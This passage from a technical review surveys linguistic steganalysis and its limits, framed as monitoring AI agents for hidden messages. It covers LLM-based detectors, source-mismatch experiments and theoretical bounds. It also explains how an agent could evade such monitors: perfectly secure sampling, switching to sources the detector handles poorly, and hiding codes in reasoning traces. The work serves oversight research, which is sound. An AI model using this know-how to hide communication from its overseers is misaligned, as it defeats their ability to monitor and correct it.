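Yi, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis*, used language models to measure the *perplexity* of text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a perplexity of 50 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 50 equally likely words. With the sender's own model, they could tell most stego objects from covers by perplexity alone. A monitor usually lacks that model, so they trained a substitute on 10,000 covers. The substitute also gave the two kinds of text clearly different perplexities, whereas an untrained network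 of the same design did not.

The detector is trained in two steps. A network first learns to predict or reconstruct innocent text, then learns from labelled examples to distinguish innocent text from text that carries a hidden message. Its accuracy was between 93% and 96% on film reviews and around 90% on tweets. The detector's dependence on the source of the innocent text is unusually clear, because the network starts by modelling one particular kind of innocent text.

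Other researchers changed the design of the detector's neural network. *State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts these designs into recurrent networks, which track dependencies across a whole sentence; convolutional networks, which examine short runs of words; and hybrids of the two. Detectors that start from a pretrained language model such as BERT generally do better than those that start from simpler word representations.

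The latest approach is to fine-tune a large language model as the detector. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B to detect whether a sentence contained a hidden message, adjusting less than 0.1% of its parameters. On film reviews in which the generator hid messages by arithmetic coding, the fine-tuned model was 89% accurate, compared with 74% for the best older detector they tested. Without fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy was 53%, close to chance. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was below 80% for sentences under ten tokens and at least 90% for those over twenty.

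All these figures come from detectors trained and tested on the same kind of text, and researchers use only a few kinds. Of the 60 detection methods in Yan and colleagues' survey, 46 use a collection of tweets, 43 a collection of film reviews and 31 a collection of news articles, and many use more than one.

### Human covers and machine-written messages

These benchmarks have a more serious problem than their age. A detector can score well on them by recognising machine-written text, whether or not it can recognise a hidden message. This is because the usual procedure, as Yan and colleagues describe it, takes human-written sentences from the collection as covers and has a language model write the stego objects.

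In Bai and colleagues' tests, the Llama detector separated human film reviews from texts with messages hidden by Discop with 85% accuracy. Discop leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged, so its KL divergence is zero at every step. If the sender implements it correctly, nobody can distinguish its output from ordinary output of the same model with the same settings. The detector must therefore have been picking up the difference between GPT-2, which wrote the Discop texts, and human reviewers.

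Results on message density support the same conclusion. Yi and colleagues used a method that gives every candidate word a code of the same length, and found that detection accuracy on film reviews fell from 96% to 93% as the message grew from one bit per word to three. Encoding one bit per word leaves two candidate words to choose from, while three bits leave eight, so the sparser message produces more predictable text. The human covers are less predictable than either. Innocent output from a model with tight truncation would be predictable for much the same reason.

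A detector of this type, if used to monitor AI agents, might flag nearly everything they say to one another, because their innocent messages are machine-written too. This inference follows directly from the Discop result, and an operator could check it in an afternoon by running the detector on the agents' ordinary output.

Detectors of AI-written text perform a related task, and evidence about them needs the same caution. DetectGPT examines how a text's probability behaves under a language model, and Binoculars compares scores from two models. Dimgba and Williams (2026) warn in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that a detector that can tell human from machine text may not be able to tell a model's encoded output from its unencoded output. By this standard, much of the literature on text steganalysis has measured something close to the first ability rather than the second.

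### From one collection of texts to another

There is more evidence about topic than about any other part of the source, and even simple statistics indicate why a change of topic causes trouble for detectors. Bai and colleagues measured the perplexity of each set of texts in their experiments. The hiding methods in the last three columns are arithmetic coding, Huffman coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, which sorts candidate tokens into groups of similar total probability.

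| Perplexity in Bai and colleagues' texts | Human covers | Arithmetic coding | Huffman coding | Adaptive grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 254 | 262 | 119 | 256 |
| News | 254 | 242 | 110 | 249 |
| Tweets | 946 | 1,016 | 635 | 1,100 |

Innocent tweets have nearly four times the perplexity of innocent film reviews. Hiding a message with arithmetic coding changes perplexity by only 3% to 7%, raising it for reviews and tweets and lowering it for news. Huffman coding halves it for reviews, but a Huffman-coded tweet still has more than twice the perplexity of an innocent review. (Huffman coding raised surprisal slightly in the temperature example, but the comparison there was with the model's own output rather than human writing.) As with photographs, the signal from hiding a message is weak compared with the variation between sources.

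Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic transfer tests, reported in *REED*. They used the same three kinds of text and five hiding methods. For each method, they trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another, in all six directions. The table gives the results for SANet, an existing detector and their baseline. Half of the test texts were covers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

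| Accuracy of SANet on a new collection | Average of six transfers | Worst transfer | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 73% | 60% (news to tweets) | 82% (reviews to news) |
| Huffman coding | 73% | 66% (tweets to news) | 79% (news to reviews) |
| Adaptive grouping | 61% | 57% (tweets to news) | 65% (news to reviews) |
| Meteor | 75% | 66% (tweets to news) | 80% (reviews to news) |
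| iMEC | 65% | 58% (tweets to news) | 71% (reviews to tweets) |

A second baseline, CADA, did worse, with averages from 53% to 70%. Both detectors had already adapted to unlabelled text from the test collection, so a detector deployed without this adaptation would presumably do no better.

As with cameras, the result depends on the direction of the change. Under arithmetic coding, a detector trained on news and tested on tweets scored 60%, while one trained on tweets and tested on news scored 75%. Under Meteor, going from tweets to news was harder. Differences in length, rather than word choice, may explain some of this. With arithmetic coding, stego texts were shorter than covers in the news collection (15 words against 19 on average) and longer in the tweets (11 against 8), so a detector that relied on length in one collection would have applied the wrong rule to the other.

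The regrets, meaning how far each detector falls short of one trained on the test collection, are unknown because the comparison above includes no such detector. In Wang and colleagues' survey, most detectors score between 87% and 98% when trained and tested on the same collection of reviews or tweets, but the hiding methods there were different and perhaps easier to detect.

These experiments change the language model in a limited sense. Lei and colleagues trained a separate generator on each collection, using small recurrent networks for the first three hiding methods and GPT-2 for the other two. The generator's weights therefore changed along with the topic and the style of the human covers, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the three. None of the experiments trains a detector on text from one family of models, such as GPT-2, and tests it on text from another.

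### The claim that language-model detectors are domain-agnostic

Bai and colleagues conclude that large language models have a "domain-agnostic ability" that makes a generic detector possible. To build one, they fine-tuned Llama on film reviews and tweets, using one hiding method for each, then tested it on five collections and up to four hiding methods. Each collection supplied 1,000 cover texts.

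| Test collection | In the training data | False-alarm rate | Accuracy across hiding methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes | 5.3% | 85–94% |
| Tweets | Yes | 21.7% | 78–80% |
| News | No | 12.4% | 77–82% |
| Commonsense | No | 22.5% | 73–77% |
| Aclimdb | No | 3.3% | 94–98% |

The accuracy on unfamiliar collections is good for this field, but Aclimdb is a weak test because it consists of film reviews, like most of the training data. The false-alarm rate varies by a factor of seven between collections. An operator who measured 5.3% on film reviews and then applied the detector to text like the Commonsense collection would get four times as many false alarms as expected.

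Not all of that variation comes from mismatch. Bai and colleagues also trained separate Llama detectors on tweets and on news, so we can calculate the generic detector's regret, which is how much its error exceeds that of a matched detector. On tweets, the regret was at most about 2 points, so the generic detector's many false alarms there reflect how hard tweets are to classify. On news, which was not in its training data, the regret was about 7 points for arithmetic coding, 13 for Huffman coding and 7 for adaptive grouping.

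Bai and colleagues point out that their generic detector usually beat older ones trained on the test collection itself. An exception was news text with Huffman coding, where their detector reached 77% and an older recurrent design trained on that material reached 79%.

Changing the hiding method hurt Llama's detection less than changing the topic. Bai and colleagues report almost no loss when they trained on arithmetic coding and tested on adaptive grouping, or the reverse, but "considerable performance degradation" when they trained on one collection of texts and tested on another. It would be fair to call the detector less dependent on the hiding method, but "domain-agnostic" is too strong given its regrets of 7 to 13 points on news articles. "Domain" here also covers only collections of text and hiding methods. Copies of GPT-2 wrote the stego objects for the three main collections, so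 the experiment provides little evidence about how the detector would perform on text from another family of models.

### Some generators are harder than others

In *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two quite different generators: VAE-Stega, an older neural network, and LLsM, a hiding scheme based on a large language model. They trained and tested a Llama-based detector separately on each. Its accuracy was 92% to 99% on VAE-Stega text and 69% to 84% on LLsM text. Bai and colleagues' detector, retrained for the same comparison, scored 78% to 97% on VAE-Stega text and 64% to 74% on LLsM text.

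Every detector had trained on the source it was tested on, so this difference reflects how hard each source's hidden messages are to detect. The generators also differed in message density. The older one's texts carried five bits per word and the newer one's only one or two, so the comparison does not establish that better language models hide messages better. With LLsM, the denser setting was easier to detect in two of three comparisons, by about 12 points each time.

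Tang and colleagues also trained a detector on both generators at once. It reached 82%, about halfway between the 97% for a mixture of VAE-Stega texts and the 68% for a mixture of LLsM texts. A single detector can apparently cover two generators without much loss if its training data includes both. The experiment did not test a generator missing from the training data.

A detector can nonetheless learn the statistical marks of a new source from a few labelled examples. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptational Steganographic Text Detection Using Few-Shot Adversary-Refinement Framework*, treat the distribution of stego text as depending on the language model, the message density and the hiding algorithm, which includes the sampling strategy. They cite earlier evidence that detection gets much worse when any one of these changes. In their tests, the covers came from the same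 generators with no message, which avoids the human-cover problem. Their classifier sorted texts into three classes with settings that were absent from its training data. It was right 71% of the time with one labelled example of each class and 78% with five, compared with 33% for guessing.

That is encouraging for an operator who can obtain labelled examples. In practice, covers from a new model are easy to get, but stego objects are harder to get unless the operator knows the hiding method and can produce them.

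### Two current models in one experiment

Dimgba and Williams' study comes closest to a test on present-day agents. They collected 160 answers from two openly available chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at temperature 0.7 with truncation at 95%, and made versions of the same answers that carried messages. Both the original answers and the versions with messages are therefore machine-written. One hiding method, called rank encoding, steers the choice among the model's eight most likely tokens and carries one bit per token. The other swaps synonyms in the finished text and carries only one to four bits per answer.

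The detector has two other language models score each answer and combines 17 features, mostly statistics of token probabilities. It was tested on topics left out of the training data.

| Detection on unseen topics, 104 answers of each kind | AUROC | Flagged at a 1% false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|
| Rank encoding | 0.99 | 51 |
| Synonym encoding | 0.73 | 1 |
| Covers | – | 1 |

The detector can find messages in machine-written text, at least when they are dense. But at the strict threshold it misses half of the rank-encoded answers despite the excellent AUROC, and it flags synonym-encoded answers no more often than covers. Dimgba and Williams also tried a looser threshold, chosen to balance precision and recall, but it flagged 35 of the 104 covers.

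The false-alarm target seems to have held when the topic changed, which would be a better result than in any of the transfers between collections. However, one false alarm in 104 covers is weak evidence, and would not be surprising even if the true rate were 4%. The texts were also all answers to questions, similar in length and written by the same two models, so they differed much less across topics than tweets and news do.

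The study does not test detection on a new model, since answers from both Qwen and Mistral were in the training data every time. There is some reason to expect worse performance on one. The ten features that describe token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.89 alone, and adding the other linguistic features raised it only to 0.90. A different temperature or a different set of weights would shift those ten features first. Training on the Qwen answers and testing on the Mistral ones would settle at least this one case without new data.

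### Noticing that the model has changed

An operator who can't predict how a new source model will affect a detector can at least try to detect when the source has changed. This is easier than detecting a hidden message, because the operator can collect as much innocent text as necessary.

In the three-token example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increases the average surprisal by 0.08 bits. The surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.5 bits, so the average over a 100-token message varies by about 0.05 bits by chance, which makes a shift of 0.08 bits hard to detect. Over 10,000 tokens, the average varies by only 0.005 bits, and the same shift is unmistakable. Sending the model a fixed set of harmless prompts every day would supply that much text at little cost.

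This calculation assumes that the probabilities stay fixed until somebody changes a setting, but in hosted models they vary anyway. The operator would first have to measure how much the model's output drifts from day to day when the settings haven't changed, and set the alarm above that level. Comparing averages also misses any change that doesn't affect the average, so it would make sense to compare the frequencies of individual tokens as well.

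Fixed prompts can also miss changes on topics they don't cover. If a provider fine-tunes its model to write differently about medicine and the daily prompts are about cooking, the test may not detect the change, even though the agents' messages about medicine already amount to text from a new source for the detector.

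## What no detector can do without knowing the source

A larger network or better training data might have prevented some of the failures in these experiments. Others would happen to any detector, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to avoid them. A few theorems help separate the two kinds of failure. They can apply to both cameras and language models, but language models meet some of the assumptions much better than cameras do, and others worse.

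### When the monitor knows the source

A monitor's task is easiest when it knows the exact probability $P_0(x)$ that an innocent sender writes a text $x$, and the exact probability $P_1(x)$ that a sender with a hidden message does. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) uses the KL divergence between the two, $D(P_0\,\|\,P_1)$, to bound how well even this monitor can do. The temperature example applied the same measure to single tokens, but here $x$ is a whole text. For a language model, the divergence between whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the innocent texts that could precede it. A code that changes the probabilities only slightly at each token can therefore produce a large divergence over a long text.

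Cachin's bound rests on the fact that no processing of a text can increase the divergence. A detector processes a text drastically, reducing it to one of two outcomes, flagged or not flagged. Call its false-alarm rate $a$ and its recall $r$. On covers, its output behaves like a biased coin that comes up "flagged" with probability $a$, and on stego objects like one that does so with probability $r$. The divergence between the two coins can't exceed the divergence between the two kinds of text:

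$$a\log_2\frac{a}{r}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-r}\;\le\;D(P_0\,\|\,P_1)$$

Solving this for $r$ at a false-alarm rate of 1% gives the following limits.

| KL divergence over the whole text | Highest possible recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.01 bits | 2.7% |
| 0.1 bits | 9.8% |
| 1 bit | 53% |
| 10 bits | 99.9% |

In the earlier example with three tokens, Huffman coding caused a divergence of about 0.015 bits per token, so a single token provides almost no evidence. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the divergence reaches about 15 bits, and a likelihood-ratio test catches about 98% of stego objects at a 1% false-alarm rate. The average-surprisal score caught only about 30% under the same conditions, so most of its misses came from a poor choice of score.

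If tokens are independent and the monitor holds its false-alarm rate fixed, then by Stein's lemma the share of stego objects it misses shrinks roughly like $2^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the divergence per token. A monitor that knows the source can therefore miss fewer of them by waiting for more text.

If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero and the inequality gives $r=a$. The detector then flags stego objects exactly as often as covers at every threshold, so it does no better than guessing. Cachin calls such a scheme *perfectly secure*. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin (2008) studied how much a sender can communicate under this condition and found that the hidden message need not be tiny.

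Perfect security is mostly theoretical for photographs. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) thought it unlikely ever to be achieved for covers as complex as digital media, because nobody knows the source perfectly. Discop already achieves it when the source is a language model. Christian Schroeder de Witt, who helped to develop another perfectly secure method, told IT Edge News in *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* that his team's method works with any software that generates content automatically.

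Whether an AI agent can do this depends on who controls the sampling. A program that draws the tokens itself can match the model's probabilities exactly. An agent that hides a message through its choice of words doesn't control the sampling, and ordinary training would not make its output with hidden messages follow exactly the same distribution as its output without them. The two might still be close enough for short messages to escape detection.

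The assumption is also hard for the monitor to meet. Cachin lets the distribution of covers depend on outside events, such as the news or the weather, as long as everyone knows them. For an agent, the equivalent of these events is the prompt and the conversation so far. An operator that hosts the agents and logs their prompts comes close to meeting the assumption, but an outsider who sees only the messages does not.

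Cachin cautions that an encrypted message would be perfectly secure if innocent messages were strings of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. By the same reasoning, matching a language model's distribution protects a sender only where that model's output counts as innocent.

### A monitor that must tolerate several sources

A second measure of distance makes it easier to deal with a monitor that doesn't know the source. The *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

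$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

For the single token above it is 0.05, because the third token appears with probability 0.25 instead of 0.20. As El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Steganography in Multimedia*, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of the best test add up to one minus this distance. Recall can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. They also use a standard inequality that links the two measures, with the KL divergence in natural logarithms:

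$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)}$$

For the single token, the right-hand side is about 0.07, slightly above the true distance. Total variation is convenient in proofs, but it overstates how well detectors with strict thresholds can perform. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it allows a recall of up to 6% on that token, while the best real test achieves 1.25%.

Suppose now that an innocent text may come from any source in a set $\mathcal{Q}$, and that the monitor can't tell which source produced it. The operator requires a false-alarm rate of at most $a$ for every source $Q$ in the set. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability that the detector flags text $x$. For any one of these sources, the recall on stego objects is

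$$r=\sum_x P_1(x)\varphi(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\varphi(x)+\sum_x\big(P_1(x)-Q(x)\big)\varphi(x)\le a+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,Q)$$

The first sum after the second equals sign is the false-alarm rate on $Q$, which is at most $a$. The other is largest when the detector flags exactly those texts that are more probable under $P_1$ than under $Q$, and it then equals the total variation distance. This holds for every $Q$ in the set, so the closest one sets the limit:

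$$r\le a+\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathrm{TV}(P_1,Q)$$

Suppose the operator approves a second model, B, whose innocent tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as model A's Huffman-coded tokens. When A was the only model, the likelihood-ratio test caught about 98% of its stego objects. With B also in use, the monitor can catch at most 1% of them without exceeding 1% false alarms on B's innocent texts. More text doesn't help, because A's stego objects and B's innocent texts have the same distribution at any length.

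No two real models would match this neatly. The bound matters most when messages are short or when one model's innocent output is close to another's stego output. The experiments described so far don't measure that distance for any pair of current models. A detector that separates the two kinds of text puts a lower limit on the distance. To show that the distance is small, an operator needs the probability of each text under both sources, which it can compute for models it runs if it also knows how the sender chooses tokens.

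A detector's false-alarm rate should be low for every source, because a low average can hide a high rate for one of them. If 2% of innocent texts come from an unusual model and the detector flags half of those, the average rises by only one percentage point, even though that model's users regularly come under suspicion.

Mixtures of sources count too. A detector that meets the limit on texts from A and on texts from B also meets it on any mixture of the two, so recall can't exceed $a$ by more than the distance to the nearest mixture. (The mixture has to consist of whole texts, each from one source. It doesn't cover a text that switches source at every word.)

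The proof places no restriction on $\varphi$, so no method of training on more sources can overcome the limit. But an operator can shrink the set $\mathcal{Q}$ to a single source for each message by logging the model, prompt and settings that produced it. The operator can also collect evidence from an agent's activations or later actions, which may distinguish cases that look the same from the text alone.

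The bound doesn't assume that tokens are independent, so it is the easiest of these results to apply to language models. An operator with a fixed list of approved models can at least say what $\mathcal{Q}$ contains, but someone running a marketplace open to agents from anywhere can't. Each additional source that the marketplace has to tolerate either lowers the limit or leaves it unchanged.

### More text with the wrong reference

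Often a monitor believes that it knows the source and is wrong. Suppose it scores each token by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and adds up the scores, using reference distributions $P_0$ for covers from source A and $P_1$ for stego objects from A. The covers actually come from another source, B, with distribution $Q$. If the tokens are independent, the average score per token on these covers is

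$$\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P_0(x)}-\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P_1(x)}=D(Q\,\|\,P_0)-D(Q\,\|\,P_1)$$

where $x$ is now a single token. This average is the *drift*, the amount by which the total score tends to rise or fall with each token. On covers from A the drift is $-D(P_0\|P_1)$, so the total falls, and on A's stego objects it is $D(P_1\|P_0)$, so the total rises. On covers from B it rises if B lies closer, in KL divergence, to A's stego objects than to A's covers. The monitor then accumulates ever stronger evidence for a message that isn't there.

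False alarms can multiply even when B's total falls. The effect of drift grows in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, but random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. An operator who wants 1% false alarms on A sets the threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above A's expected total. As $n$ grows, the threshold divided by $n$ approaches A's drift. Any source with a higher drift than A will therefore exceed the threshold almost every time, given enough text. If B has a lower drift than A, its false alarms disappear, but the detector may also miss B's stego objects.

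In an invented example, the monitor counts the tokens that have a single feature, such as being a common word. The feature occurs at a rate of 0.50 in text from source A, 0.51 in text from A with hidden messages, and 0.52 in innocent text from source B. The likelihood-ratio score rises with this count, so the operator can set a threshold on the count.

| Tokens | Threshold for 1% false alarms on A | Recall on A's stego objects | False-alarm rate on B |
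|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 537 | 4.5% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 5,116 | 37% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 50,368 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The first row can be checked by hand. Source A produces the feature 500 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.8, so the threshold is $500+2.33\times15.8\approx537$. A's stego objects average 510 occurrences, which is 1.7 standard deviations below the threshold, while B's covers average 520, which is only 1.1 below.

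With 100,000 tokens, the detector catches practically every message from A at a 1% false alarm rate. It also flags practically every innocent text from B, which a test on A alone would not reveal. B's innocent texts are flagged more often than A's stego objects at every length because their drift is about 0.0009 bits per token, three times that of A's stego objects.

Agents can easily produce this much text, since 500 messages of 200 tokens each make 100,000 tokens. A monitor looking for a sparse code would naturally combine an agent's messages. Real tokens aren't independent, and the rate of a feature changes with the topic, so the numbers would differ. But if the average score converges over long texts, the same argument applies, perhaps with a much larger $n$.

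A monitor that knows about both sources can avoid this failure by flagging counts that fall between the typical values for A and B. The extra text that made the first detector fail allows this one to work. With 100,000 tokens, flagging counts between 50,368 and 51,632 catches nearly all of A's stego objects, with about 1% false alarms on each source.

But this repair works only if no innocent source lies in between. If operators can adjust the temperature freely, innocent rates might take any value from 0.50 to 0.52, including 0.51. The monitor would then have to tolerate a source identical to A's stego objects on this feature, and by the earlier bound, the monitor's recall could not exceed its false-alarm rate.

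Another possible repair is to reset the threshold using covers from B. This works if a hidden message also raises the rate in B, say from 0.52 to 0.53. Image researchers make a similar assumption, which Mallet and colleagues describe as the shift hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that the same hiding method shifts the statistics in the same way whatever the cover source. Text may not behave like this.

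Truncation can make a wrong reference fail much sooner. A reference model with truncated sampling gives some tokens probability zero, so a single one of them in a text rules that source out. In the three-token example, truncation at 80% removes the third token. If the operator switched truncation off without updating the monitor, the third token would return with probability 0.20, and 89% of innocent texts would contain it within the first ten tokens.

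### How much a sender can hide

More text helps a monitor that has the right reference, but it also lets the sender hide more. Under the *square root law*, detectability stays roughly constant if the length of the hidden message grows with the square root of the size of the cover (Vlasov, 2019, *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*). A sender with four times as much text can therefore hide only twice as much at the same risk, which means halving the density of the message.

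The three-rate example shows why. Hiding a message in 1,000 tokens raised the rate of the feature by 0.01, which is about 10 extra occurrences against random variation of 16. In 100,000 tokens the random variation is ten times larger, about 160, so the sender can add about 100 extra occurrences. That raises the rate by only 0.001, and a monitor with the correct threshold still catches 4.5% of the messages. If each occurrence carries a fixed amount of information, the sender can hide ten times as much information in a hundred times as much text.

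In general, if hiding a message changes a small fraction $\gamma$ of $n$ tokens, and the changed tokens don't exactly follow the source model's distribution, the KL divergence per token is roughly proportional to $\gamma^2$ and the total to $n\gamma^2$. To keep the total constant as $n$ grows, $\gamma$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the number of changed tokens, $n\gamma$, grows like $\sqrt n$.

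Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested the law for single covers with three real hiding methods. Vlasov repeated the test on two large sets of JPEG images with newer hiding and detection methods, and the law still held. A slightly larger allowance, proportional to $\sqrt n\log n$, fitted her results somewhat better. Both studies used images, so applying their results to text is an inference.

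That inference depends on what the sender knows. Ker (2010) complained in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* that theorems in this field sometimes leave such assumptions unstated, and extended the theory to detectors that don't know the source exactly.

| What the sender knows about the source | What the detector knows | How much the sender can hide safely |
|---|---|---|
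| Everything | Everything | Grows in proportion to the length of the cover |
| Less than everything | Everything | Grows with the square root of the length |
| – | Less than everything | Follows a parallel to the square root law, under Ker's formal model |

The first row is perfect security. An exact match leaves no divergence to accumulate, so the sender can use every token at full density indefinitely. A sender who controls a language model's sampling can belong in this row, where the square root law does not limit how much it can send. An agent that encodes messages through imperfect word choices more plausibly belongs in the second row, provided that the monitor knows the source. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, recommends the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

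Even as a rule of thumb, the law doesn't give a safe number of bits to hide, because, as El-Arsh and colleagues point out, its constant of proportionality is unknown. They derived a limit for multimedia covers and found that existing methods hide considerably more than it allows, partly because the limit assumes an optimal detector and real ones are weaker. The assumed detector also knows the distribution of covers, which an operator no longer knows when the model changes.

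A change of source can also expose the sender. Suppose the sender's program reproduces the model's distribution at temperature 0.7, and the operator then moves all agents to temperature 1. In the three-token example, the sender's texts now differ from everyone else's by about 0.017 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens the difference adds up to 17 bits, which is enough for a monitor that has updated its own reference to detect nearly all such texts. Innocent agents that kept the old temperature would trigger the same alarm, so the monitor would know only that the source was unusual and would still have to determine whether it was hiding anything.

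### What unlabelled text can't reveal

An operator with a new model can usually collect plenty of its output but doesn't know which texts, if any, carry messages. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a general bound on how a classifier fares in this position. Let $h$ be a detector from some class $\mathcal{H}$, for instance all networks of a given design, with error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the old source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the new one. Then

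$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big)$$

The operator can measure the first term with labelled examples from the old source. The second term depends on $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, which is based on how often two detectors from the class disagree. Each pair has a gap between the share of old texts and the share of new texts on which the two disagree, and $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest such gap. It reflects only differences that detectors of this design can pick up, and the operator can estimate it without labels.

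The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error on the two sources that any single detector in the class could have. Measuring it requires labels from the new source. It is also a lower bound on the total error of every detector in the class, so if $\lambda$ is large, a detector that does well on the old source must do badly on the new one.

Unlabelled text may not reveal this. Suppose that a feature occurs at a rate of 0.50 in covers and 0.52 in stego objects in source A, that these rates are reversed in source B, and that half of the texts from each source carry messages. The unlabelled texts from A and B then look exactly alike, so the second term is zero. But a detector that is almost perfect on A gets almost everything wrong on B, and $\lambda$ is 1.

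Complete reversals are probably rare, but the text experiments showed partial ones. In Bai and colleagues' data, arithmetic coding raised perplexity for film reviews and tweets but lowered it for news. A method that adapts a detector by making the old and new texts look alike could match their overall statistics perfectly and still align one source's covers with the other's stego objects. For images, Mallet and colleagues list the missing labels as one reason such adaptation is hard to construct.

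Operators of language models have an advantage over image analysts because they can generate new covers (outputs with no hidden message) and measure the false-alarm rate directly. This assumes that the model isn't already encoding anything in its ordinary output, an assumption that is especially hard to justify for reasoning traces. Nobody can measure a detector's recall on a code that the agents developed themselves until somebody finds an example of it.

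The bound is also limited to the ordinary error rate. In the earlier example of a system with 100,000 innocent messages and ten that hide something, a detector that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.01%. A detector could therefore have a small $\varepsilon_T$ and still miss every covert message.

### When the sender chooses the source

In the cases so far, the source changed for reasons unrelated to the monitor. But a sender who suspects that a detector works badly on some sources has good reason to use one of them. According to Mallet and colleagues, *The Non-Zero-Sum Game of Steganography in Heterogeneous Environments* (Giboulot, Pevný and Ker, 2023) turned an earlier sketch of this idea into a formal game. The sender picks a cover source and the analyst picks a detector, neither knowing the other's choice. The analyst does best when the detector matches the source, and the sender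 does best when it doesn't.

The mismatch helps the sender because it can cause false alarms. An unfamiliar source may produce many innocent texts with high scores, so the analyst has to raise the threshold to keep the false alarm rate acceptable. The sender's messages then score below the threshold and go undetected.

A simplified, invented version has two sources and two detectors, each with its threshold set for the same false-alarm rate. The numbers are recall.

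| | Detector built for X | Detector built for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses X | 80% | 20% |
| Sender uses Y | 10% | 50% |

If the monitor always uses the detector for X, a sender who learns this switches to Y, and recall is 10%. If the monitor always uses the detector for Y, the sender switches to X, and recall is 20%. The monitor does better by choosing unpredictably, using the detector for X 30% of the time and the one for Y 70% of the time. Recall is then 38% whichever source the sender uses. Against an equally careful monitor, the sender does best by using X 40% of the time, even though matched detectors work best on X.

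This version treats every gain for one side as an equal loss for the other. In practice, false alarms on innocent users are a loss for the monitor but don't necessarily benefit the sender. If the monitor can run both detectors on every message, it may do better than if it picks one, although their false alarms would add up unless it raised the thresholds.

An AI agent often has fewer sources to choose from than a person with several cameras. It usually can't replace its own weights or reset its temperature, but it may be able to call another model as a tool, or change the topic and style of what it writes. Outside organisations may run their agents on any model they like.

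The sender also has to avoid standing out. If nobody else in a system uses a particular model, switching to it draws attention even if the detector performs badly on it. The safest choice for the sender is a source that many innocent agents use and that the detector handles poorly. Mallet and colleagues note that researchers have tested the game only in very constrained scenarios, so it is more useful for identifying this incentive than for predicting how often a real sender would escape detection.

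## Training and calibrating a detector for many sources

Training a new detector on the new source fully fixes the mismatch. Image analysts can seldom do this, because the sender would have to reveal how the images were made. An operator that hosts AI agents often can, if it knows which hiding method to look for. Other monitors need a method that requires less information, and even this operator needs something to use until the new detector is ready.

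### One detector for each source

An analyst who knows which sources to expect can train a detector for each and add a selector, a program that chooses which detector to use on each object. Mallet and colleagues call this the atomistic approach. If the pool of detectors includes the right one and the selector picks it, the results are as good as a matched detector's.

In *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database* (2014), Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont clustered pictures from the photo-sharing site TwitPic by statistical similarity and trained one detector per cluster. With 150,000 training images, a single detector classified 95.39% of the test images correctly, and six detectors classified 96.06% correctly. With seven, accuracy fell to 95.72% because each detector had too few training images. The gain is small, and the test images came from the same website at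 a different date, so many of their sources had probably been in the training data.

*Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2023) tested selection on a larger scale. The researchers processed raw photographs in 1,000 ways, varying the denoising, shrinking and sharpening, and trained a simple detector on each version. They then treated each version in turn as an unknown target, from which the analyst had 500 unlabelled images. The table compares five rules for choosing a detector when half of those images carried a message.

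| Rule for choosing the training source | Median regret | Worst regret | Targets with regret above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight representative sources, chosen for each image | 1.4 points | 25 points | 8.7% |
| One of eight representative sources, chosen for the whole set by majority vote | 8.0 points | 26 points | 89% |
| Closest average statistics | 1.7 points | 26 points | 20% |
| Closest distribution (maximum mean discrepancy) | 1.5 points | 19 points | 8.7% |
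| Smallest chordal distance | 0.7 points | 16 points | 2.0% |

The *chordal distance* compares the main directions in which the statistics of two sets of images vary. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, the distance is

$$d=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sin^2\theta_i$$

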